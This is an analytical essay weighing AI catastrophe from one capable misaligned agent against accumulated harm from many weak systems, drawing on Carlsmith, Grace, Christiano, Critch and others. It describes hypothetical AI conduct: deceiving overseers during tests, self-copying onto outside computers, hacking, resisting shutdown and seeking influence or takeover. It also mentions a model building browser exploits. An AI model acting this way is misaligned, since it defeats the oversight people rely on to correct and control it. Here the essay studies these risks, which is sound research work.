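# Harm from many weak AI systems compared with harm from one highly capable agent

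## The two threat models and how they differ

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about where the worst harm would come from. Some expect it from a single system that becomes able to outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it. Others expect it from the combined effect of many systems, most of them cheap, narrow or unreliable.

Suppose a company uses a very capable AI system to run much of its own research. Training has left the system with a goal that nobody chose, and the system can work out that its makers would correct the goal if they noticed it, so it behaves well under test. Meanwhile it copies itself to rented computers outside the company, earns money and breaks into other organisations' networks. By the time anyone understands what is happening, nobody can switch it off.

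Many weak AI systems could cause serious harm even if no highly capable agent ever does. Suppose that over ten years, banks, employers, hospitals and courts hand routine decisions to cheap AI systems, most of which rest on the same few models. The systems reject the same applicants and miss the same frauds, while criminals use similar models to phone millions of pensioners. The staff who used to catch mistakes have left. When a financial crash or a long power cut comes, the institutions that would ordinarily deal with it are no longer able to.

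The runaway research system illustrates the single-agent model, in which catastrophe comes from one highly capable AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The decay of institutions illustrates the many-systems model, in which serious harm comes from the sum or interaction of many AI systems, none of them able to cause it alone. (Kasirzadeh's terms "decisive" and "accumulative" risk, for one overwhelming event and for a build-up of smaller harms, divide the subject along a similar line.)

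An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. A system is misaligned when its aims or habits differ from what its developers and users intend. The runaway research system has a misaligned aim, while a chatbot that flatters its users has a misaligned habit. Flattery is a nuisance in one conversation, but it may be more serious when repeated across a billion.

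A person can accept both threat models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists as sources of catastrophe both "rogue AIs" and competitive races, which push companies and armies to hand control to unsafe systems. But in practice people choose between the two models because attention and money are limited.

### What a threat model decides

A threat model describes what could cause harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares threat modeling to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers prepare for failures that are plausible enough without having to prove they will happen. Bales assumes a future in which no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues its goal without limit. These assumptions rule out the runaway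 research system, so his argument covers what could go wrong even if no such system appears, and it is not evidence against that danger.

Someone worried about a single runaway system will test one model at a time, before release, for the ability to deceive its overseers, copy itself or resist a shutdown. In the scenario where institutions decay, every model could pass those tests. To detect that threat, a tester would have to compare the mistakes of different models and find out which organisations rely on which models. Funders face a similar choice between research on controlling very capable systems and duller work, such as keeping incident records or making hospitals able to run without their software. Definitions can also influence the choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, defines threat modelling as a search for vulnerabilities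 in "an AI model or system". The singular probably wasn't meant to exclude groups of systems, but a team that took it literally would never examine two systems together.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts a threat model into law by requiring large AI developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a "single incident", to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute defines frontier models as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

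A fraud that takes $1,000 from each of two million people causes $2 billion in losses, twice the statutory figure, but in two million separate incidents. A court might treat the whole campaign as one incident, because the statute's wording is open to argument. The fraudsters may also be using a model far below California's training threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of that threshold. In their findings, the legislators acknowledge that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

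Some standard terms leave it unclear which threat model a writer has in mind. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "systemic risk" means risk from the way widespread AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, but in the European Union's AI Act it means risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. The safety report's glossary includes a passive form, in which people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many important functions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead sort risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic effects that can arise even when no single system behaves badly. Misalignment in their sense is close to the single-agent model, systemic effects are close to the many-systems model, and misuse can belong to either.

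### Four scales inside one phrase

An AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can share the same weights, so a bank that puts an AI assistant in 4,000 branches may be running 4,000 copies of one model. A frontier model, in the ordinary sense, is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Which models qualify changes with every major release, whereas California's definition uses a fixed number of operations.

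An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so it can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Nobody can recall weights after their release. Release also means that the developer's computing capacity no longer limits how many copies can run. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its computing capacity; once the weights were released, other organisations could host the model on their own computers. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

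The phrase "many weak systems versus one strong agent" combines four properties that can vary separately: how capable each system is, how many systems there are, how far their errors coincide, and whether they coordinate. The last two are the easiest to confuse. Two hiring filters that wrongly reject the same applicant have coinciding errors, even if they never exchange a message. Two trading agents may react to each other all day while making opposite mistakes. Five cases show how differently these properties can combine.

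| Case | Capability of each system | Number of systems | Do their errors coincide? | Do they coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scam chatbot | Modest: it has to hold a conversation | Thousands of conversations at once | Mostly, since the copies share a model and a script | Hardly; a criminal sets them all going |
| A hiring filter used by many firms | Low and narrow | One product, many employers | Almost completely | No |
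| A market of trading agents | Moderate, in one field | Hundreds or thousands, with different owners | Partly, depending on shared models and data | Through prices, and perhaps by collusion |
| A thousand instances of one frontier model | High and general | A thousand | Largely, though different tasks and some randomness separate them | Only if someone connects them |
| A single superintelligence (a system far better than people at almost every mental task) | Extreme | One | There is no second system to compare | It needs no partner |

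The scam chatbot and the hiring filter both belong to the many-systems model, but they do harm in different ways. For the scammer, numbers are enough. Coinciding errors are even a weakness, because a bank that learns to recognise one script can block all the copies. The hiring filter does its damage through coincidence. An applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects can try the next firm, and if the next firm uses the same filter, trying again achieves nothing. (Researchers express the overlap as an error correlation, a number that reaches 1 when two systems make identical mistakes.)

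A thousand instances of the same capable model can fit either threat model. If each works alone, a blind spot in their shared weights can produce a thousand failures in the same week, which is a many-systems problem even though no individual system is weak. If somebody connects the instances, and training has given them all the same unintended aim, they amount to one agent that can work on a thousand tasks at once. Something as ordinary as giving them a shared message board could move them from the first threat model to the second.

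Coordination can also raise capability. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work) may first appear as a patchwork of weaker agents with complementary skills. These agents might form groups, as people form corporations, or trade in markets, where prices combine information that no participant has in full. The paper cites Drexler's 2019 proposal that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many task-bounded services working together than from a single agent. If that is right, a market of trading agents could become highly capable while each agent in it stayed mediocre, and testing any one agent would not reveal the change.

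The single-agent model depends on extreme capability, or on enough coordination to substitute for it. The many-systems model needs neither, but it does need many systems and some reason why their failures would coincide or make one another worse.

### How weak is "weak"?

Positions also change fastest on the capability scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind on the day their weights were released.

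Three months is probably the low end for how far open models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capability index. But the frontier has gained only about 14 points a year on that index since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Either progress has sped up lately or four months understates the lag. The lag also varies by skill, and Barry found a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. I think most testers would agree that the private tests deserve more weight, because a developer can hardly train on unpublished questions.

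Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap to the most capable existing systems even wider.

Open-weight models are not necessarily small or cheap. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives that model's size as 3 trillion parameters, or weights, far too many for a home computer. But Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI also calculated that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and performance levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. A job that costs $100 today would cost $2.50 in a year at the 40-fold rate and about $11 at the slowest rate. The steepest falls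 were recent, and Epoch AI is not sure they will last. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) add in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so the frontier can stay expensive while last year's frontier becomes cheap.

If these trends hold, the systems that a spammer can afford to run by the thousand in December 2027 will be about as capable as the best public models of December 2026. People will call them weak, and they will be weak compared with the frontier models of that time.

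Open-weight models that trail the best closed models may still be dangerous. According to Barry, the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is six to seven months behind. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working one-click attacks. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The short lag also complicates the single-agent threat model. If a closed model became able to cause a catastrophe alone, and open developers kept pace, a comparable model might be available for download within a year. The world would then contain many strong systems, which neither threat model describes.

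### Three sizes of harm

Large total losses are the most familiar size of harm. Fraud that takes $200 from each of 50 million people costs $10 billion, but every bank, court and hospital may still open the next morning. In a disaster in one sector, something that people depend on stops working. Bales's example is WannaCry, the 2017 malware attack that disrupted Britain's National Health Service at a cost of £92 million. That is less than a fiftieth of the loss in the hypothetical fraud, so money alone is a poor way to tell these sizes of harm apart.

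The largest harm is a catastrophe from which civilisation does not recover. Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent dictatorship.

The word "catastrophic" doesn't distinguish the two threat models, because its definition varies so widely. California's statute uses it for harm that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Grey and Segerie reserve it for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but still allows eventual recovery. They call anything worse "existential". Two people can therefore agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk while using thresholds that differ by a factor of about sixteen million.

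Evidence is also much better for some sizes of harm than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, but for risks from future capabilities it has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The single-agent model concerns the largest harms, for which there can be no past cases to count. The many-systems model starts with plenty of cases of small harms and has to explain how they grow. Bales proposes that different harms aggravate one another, and claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. Billions lost to fraud are evidence that weak systems do a large amount of harm in total, but they would be evidence about collapse only if the losses also disabled something a society needs in order to recover.

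## Arguments that the main danger is one highly capable agent

Nobody can count past AI takeovers, so people who expect the worst harm from a single capable agent argue mainly from premises about how such an agent would behave. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Orthogonality: a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goals could be.
2. Instrumental convergence: for most goals, an agent will do better if it gains resources and avoids being shut down.
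3. Capability: a planner sufficiently better than people could do both, even while people tried to stop it.
4. Deployment: companies and governments have strong incentives to build such planners and put them to work, without being sure of their goals.

Together these premises imply that a capable system with a bad goal would be very dangerous. Whether anyone will build one also depends on what goals training produces, which the premises don't establish. Much of the disagreement is about this.

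### What the two theses claim

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Since good planning can serve any end, a system could be very intelligent in this sense and care only about calculating the digits of pi. He allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

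The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could be highly intelligent without being kind, but it doesn't establish how likely a machine is to be unkind.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different final goals would share many subgoals. For example, an agent built to calculate digits of pi would produce more of them if it kept running, if nobody changed its goal, and if it had better reasoning, better technology and more computers. It could therefore resist being switched off even if it didn't hate people. An agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might also keep using resources, to check that there really were 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

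Bostrom cautions that his examples work best for an agent without serious rivals. An agent competing with others of similar power may find that expansion is not worth the resources, and he says that nobody yet fully understands how rivalry changes the incentives. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so it is far from obvious that an agent would have no serious rivals.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

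*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) puts numbers on the steps of the argument, so that readers can dispute each one separately. It focuses on systems that make and carry out plans, understand what having power over people would let them do, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.

He also focuses on a narrower kind of misalignment. Suppose an AI system running an electricity grid has a faulty goal that makes it supply only one of two towns during storms. People may die, but the system isn't trying to gain anything. It would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocked engineers who tried to remove it.

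| What would have to happen by 2070 | Probability, if the rows above hold | All rows so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
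| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact figure, because his low and high guesses for the individual premises produced overall estimates from about 1% to 40%.

Others thought the method made the risk look too small. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like a lot. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected that Carlsmith asked what it would take to reach catastrophe, when he could have asked what it would take to reach safety. If the question is reversed, safety needs many things to go right. Carlsmith anticipated part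 of this, and warned that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the final estimate. But he also suspected a bias in the other direction, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

AI progress since 2021 mostly affects the first two rows. Someone who now treats both as certain and keeps Carlsmith's numbers for the other four gets an overall probability of just under 10%. Anyone whose estimate is much higher or lower has to disagree with Carlsmith about whether training produces power-seeking systems and whether people could stop them.

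According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences that threaten humanity's survival. Their main reason, given in the online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After*, is that developers have to align a system before it is able to kill them, and the alignment then has to hold once it is able to. They argue that no experiment on a weaker system can reproduce the conditions of that later stage.

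### Why weak systems might not be a substitute

People who hold the single-agent view usually accept that weak systems will do a lot of damage, but they doubt that it could ever add up to a permanent loss of control.

One reason is that some tasks cannot be split into parts easy enough for weak systems. Grace (2022), who criticises the single-agent argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this with mathematicians. If several can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, adding more mathematicians of the same ability would not let humanity solve a ten. Long plans pose a related difficulty, because one bad mistake in the middle can spoil everything after it. Carlsmith notes that organisations outdo individuals especially on work that can be done in parallel. It is hard to say how many tasks these limits prevent groups of weak systems from doing.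 The Manhattan Project divided its work among about 100,000 people and produced an atomic bomb, although its staff included some of the best physicists alive.

Weak systems also tend to fail where people can see them. A company whose cleaning robots killed its customers' cats would not sell many robots. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, which gave every manufacturer a reason to be careful. But visible failures don't always lead to repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves complain, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), that chatbots were still flattering their users months after highly publicised cases of psychosis and suicide. They say developers retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rarer, without finding out what caused it. If that is right, the faults of weak systems may last long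 enough to accumulate, as the many-systems model assumes.

Societies have survived very expensive disasters. Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the country still has courts, banks and elections. This is fair evidence that a large economic loss does not by itself end a civilisation, although the pandemic left most of the country's ability to recover intact.

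The last reason is that an agent that plans can try to spread and can change its methods when people change theirs. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does neither. On this view, a society can eventually correct any passive harm, and only an adversary that learns from each correction can keep defeating that society.

Carlsmith's own analogy with climate change weakens the argument that a harm needs a planning adversary behind it to outlast correction. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the danger in the 1980s, yet emissions went on rising for decades without any machine planning it. Some of the resistance to cuts came from people who profited from emissions. A passive harm can therefore outlast repeated correction if enough people have an interest in it. Of these reasons, the need for a planning adversary looks weakest and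 the need for long, unbroken competence looks strongest.

The term "one agent" is also slightly inaccurate, because Carlsmith says the danger doesn't require a single system to dominate the world. He points out that chimpanzees have no say in how people run the planet, even though no one person or institution rules it. Many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position. He even allows that uncoordinated power-seeking by many systems, each doing limited harm, could add up to catastrophe. But he does require that the systems plan and seek power over people, which excludes a thousand scam chatbots, however much money they take.

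### Do useful systems have to seek power?

The most dangerous kind of agent is a maximiser, which always takes whatever action best serves one fixed set of preferences. Grace replies that no physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the necessary calculation is intractable, and that useful systems may fall far short of that. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. One could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when in the hallway, that together tidy a house. Those reflexes would not lead the machine to acquire a faster processor or hide from its owner.

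She expects the market to favour something like this. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and if maximisers are hard to use safely, customers will notice the smaller accidents first. An AI system's goals may also be too short-term to be dangerous. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to save up for better chess lessons. Taking over the world would also take enormous resources. An AI system told to increase Amazon's market share within the law might sell people far too many things without ever concluding that killing people was its best strategy.

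Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on maximisers. In his version, a system needs only to plan in pursuit of a faulty goal and to notice that more money, more computing power or continued operation would help. The reflex machine does not fit that description, but a system that can run a project for months and handle unforeseen problems probably does. He agrees that much depends on whether such systems are really more useful than the alternatives, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that they are not.

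Grace described a market where most demand is for systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output. That description is out of date, because developers now sell agents for long software jobs. Her point that an agent need not be a maximiser holds up better, since an agent can plan a long piece of work and still stop when the job is done, as a conscientious contractor would.

The argument also depends on which goals training produces. Some writers have argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one component, such as boredom, would ruin the result. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might omit the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. If AI systems learn values from examples as well as they learn faces, their errors may be no larger than the differences between people's values.

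The comparison is flawed because an image generator has nothing to gain from drawing a good face, while a planner that understands it is in training might behave well in order to be released. Grace concedes that if training creates such a system, its real goals could be almost anything. She therefore disagrees with those who see a single agent as the main danger largely about how often training produces systems that only pretend to have good goals, a question researchers can begin to answer with behavioural tests on frontier models.

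### Could one agent overpower everyone else?

Bostrom's successors often say that people dominate other species because people are more intelligent. Grace thinks this overstates the role of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, mostly because of knowledge that other people discovered and shared. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project still took a great deal of work after the brilliant John von Neumann joined it.

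Intelligence doesn't seem to give people overwhelming power. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. AI systems would start without property, votes or trusted friends, and they would face people who have AI tools of their own.

These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly superhuman system could take over quickly by itself. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a large group of such systems, or one system far beyond the human range, could do so. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, the advantages she credits for human success. Coordination may be especially easy for copies of one model. She treats the total amount of AI thinking, and the share of it directed at gaining power, as open empirical questions.

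Carlsmith is also cautious about whether trillion-dollar damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity, and puts the probability of that step at 40%. A system trying to expand might need laboratories, factories and human helpers, all of which are hard to hide. Chip factories also cost billions of dollars. The defenders would have better monitoring than people had in 2021, along with AI systems that behaved as intended.

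Grace's last objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, and nobody has managed to give them exactly the right aims. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end civilisation, so anyone who thinks AI is different should say which difference matters. Carlsmith had already suggested one. A corporation consists of people, so human abilities limit it and human values guide it, and neither would be true of a corporation staffed entirely by AI. That seems a sound answer, but it makes the danger depend on how many people remain inside the institutions that use AI, which is also a concern in the many-systems model.

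Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Would anyone give it the chance?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the deployment premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to change how they worked. They also distinguish capability from power. They argue that a system may be very capable in a laboratory, but it affects the world only through the access people give it, and people can limit that access with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs.

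Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove reliable at less important decisions long before anyone let it make important ones, and that a system with judgment poor enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail at that earlier stage. They regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem, which developers can work on before and after release. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and the erosion of trust deserve more attention than a runaway superintelligence.

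Giving an AI system more access as it proves reliable works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that understands them and is waiting for a chance to seize power. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people. In the laboratory, they design vaccines and win elections for their users in exchange for food and entertainment. They don't care about being helpful, and would seize power if that got them more food. Each success makes it harder to keep them locked up, especially for a government whose rivals have started using such chimpanzees too. An AI system with similar motives would gain access by earning trust through reliable work.

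Reasoning alone can't settle this disagreement, because each side relies on an untested assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that organisations will stay cautious under competition, while Carlsmith assumes that an AI's deception can last through years of use. Faster technical progress means these assumptions will be tested sooner, but it is weak evidence of how much access a hospital or an army will grant AI systems.

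### The argument that there may be no warning

Weak systems are more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, so Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", early incidents in which AI systems lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission. But he expects fewer as systems improve, whether or not the underlying problem has been fixed. A system that can recognize why power is useful may also recognize that clumsy attempts to gain it get punished. Training a model not to lie may also teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect.

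Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may see nothing dramatic until it is too late. They write that any disaster people survive will almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and that developers could then blame its weakness. For example, if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a bioweapon, the company might conclude that it needed a cleverer chatbot that could spot the trick.

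Some people who see one highly capable agent as the main danger also doubt that the world would respond well to a clear warning. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA could trace the probable causes because its engineers understood every component, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Nobody understands an AI model that well. Covid-19 might have led the world to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, whatever the pandemic's origin, but such research largely continued.

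Critics have focused on the assumption that superintelligence would arrive suddenly. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence, and so treats AI helpers as either too weak for alignment research or too dangerous to use. A commenter there suggested that a warning might come from a system that tried to take over with only a 10% chance of success because it expected a more powerful successor to replace it. The commenter added that a system with a 95% chance would still be new, so earlier failures would not prove that later systems were safe. A gradual approach to superintelligence does seem to help. In the discussion of *The Problem*, another commenter estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. A review in Lawfare calls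 the book's thesis unproven, partly because the book does not settle what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

Some warning seems more likely than none, because systems of many different abilities will exist before any of them is unbeatable. It is much less certain that people would act on the warning.

### What would count for or against it

Proponents of the two threat models disagree about how much danger would remain if developers learned to make each AI system do what its designers intended. Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better. Andrew Critch, the researcher he is answering, thinks the harder problem is many people delegating to many systems at once. Severe harm from many systems that had each behaved as intended would therefore support the many-systems model, while repeated serious incidents caused by individual systems pursuing unintended goals would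 support the single-agent model.

The two models also differ on what drives the danger. In the single-agent model, danger rises with a system's ability to plan, even if only a few copies of it exist, whereas in the many-systems model it could grow for years without any improvement in capability. If the single-agent model is right, we would expect to see systems acquire money, access or copies of themselves beyond what a task requires, and do so more often as their planning improves.

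Grace, who argues the opposite case, makes testable predictions. If she is right about goals, companies that try to build systems without long-term aims will do so easily, training will never produce an agent unexpectedly, and inconsistent systems will not make themselves more consistent. A few clear counterexamples would weaken her position considerably.

A fall in visible incidents could mean that developers are solving the problem, or that systems are learning to behave well only when watched. To tell which, researchers need to compare how a model behaves when it has signs of being watched with how it behaves when it has none. If the difference stayed small as models became more capable, the argument that a dangerous agent would give no warning would be much weaker.

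## Arguments that the main danger is the sum of many systems

Between them, supporters of the many-systems model describe at least four ways AI systems could collectively do permanent harm: by pursuing whatever is easy to measure, by competing until people no longer take part in decisions, by weakening institutions until a shock breaks them, and by making human work unnecessary. Each depends on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

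### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how AI could cause a slow catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects machine learning to make people far better at reaching goals they can measure over short periods, and to do much less for their other goals. It is already easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Similarly, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less help to a friend who wants Bob to work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because nobody can quickly score the result.

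Suppose a police force tells an AI system to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first, better policing may be the easiest way to do both. Later, it may be easier for the system to hide police failures and discourage complaints. Companies pursuing profit could similarly drift into manipulating customers and capturing their regulators. Their shareholders might try to do some good with the money, while advisers skilled at persuasion convince them it is working.

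People would notice some of this and choose better measures, and Christiano expects that to succeed for a while. But once society became too complicated for anyone to design the corrections unaided, people would give that job to AI systems too, which would learn it by trial and error against another measurable target. By then, a serious reform would lower the scores of millions of systems, so their combined efforts would work against it.

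He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for some time, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether the systems were any worse than corporate lobbyists. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

AI might also make people better at reasoning, which would help them keep up. But Christiano lists increasing someone's knowledge as a goal that is hard to measure, while reducing their feeling of uncertainty is easy to measure. A system trained on users' approval could make them more confident without making them more knowledgeable. The argument would be much weaker if developers learned to train systems directly to improve users' understanding.

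The number of systems also matters, because people have limited time to supervise them. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with a listener that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system if there are fewer systems and more human work goes into each one.

The second half of *What failure looks like* is closer to the single-agent model because it describes capable planners with bad goals, although there are many of them and none is in command. In its scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence, because of instrumental convergence, and they behave well as long as this gains them more influence. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war or natural disaster causes a few systems to fail, the disruption causes others to fail, and the influence-seeking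 systems stop cooperating.

Christiano attributes both halves to developers failing to make AI systems try to do what their designers intend. If developers succeeded, most of the danger he describes would go away. Critch and Kulveit find this less reassuring.

### Competition that no company controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that carry on when someone disturbs them and don't depend on who performs which step. He thinks competition between automated companies could be a process of this kind, and that it could end in human extinction. His example of such a process is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and the person in front may change several times without changing where the group ends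 up.

His story starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Heavily automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing find it quickest to trade with one another. They soon form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and the staff leave with generous retirement packages.

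Nobody has an obvious reason to object, because the web sells excellent goods at very low prices. It also does no harm under competition law that defines harm as making consumers worse off. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone relies on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

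Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same because faster producers keep outcompeting slower ones. In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the web, and regulators demand regular reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask for a shutdown, which governments could achieve only through civil war.

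Critch wrote all three stories, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, and he could presumably have written one in which the regulators won. He also mentions research showing that companies have sometimes raced to improve their safety standards. Still, the variations show why fixing one company might achieve little, since a less careful competitor could take its customers.

A more serious difficulty is that competition alone doesn't explain why the goods stop reaching people. If AI managers faithfully served their companies' shareholders, the companies could compete as hard as before, and the shareholders would presumably still want drinking water. Critch's version avoids this difficulty by adding misalignment to competition, since the companies' real goals are whatever training happened to leave in their software. Faithful managers might still ruin something that nobody owns, because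 each company's shareholders may gain from its pollution if most of the damage falls on other people. But governments have dealt with problems like this before, with mixed success, and it isn't obvious that automation would stop them from doing so again.

Critch accepts two kinds of remedy and thinks both may be necessary. Developers could give all the agents strong preferences against pushing people aside, and governments could reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Nobody has yet worked out what level would be tolerable in any industry.

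### Accumulated damage and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from AI build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, assumed in most writing about existential risk from AI, in which the catastrophe is one overwhelming event.

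Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, borrows a method called systems analysis to explain how small harms could become a large one. A system in this sense is a set of parts that affect one another, with a boundary around them. The analysis follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. The fault spreads to other systems that depend on that model.
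3. The effects grow, either because later systems build on the false output or because the disturbance travels round a loop and returns stronger.
4. The whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as glass under increasing pressure finally shatters.

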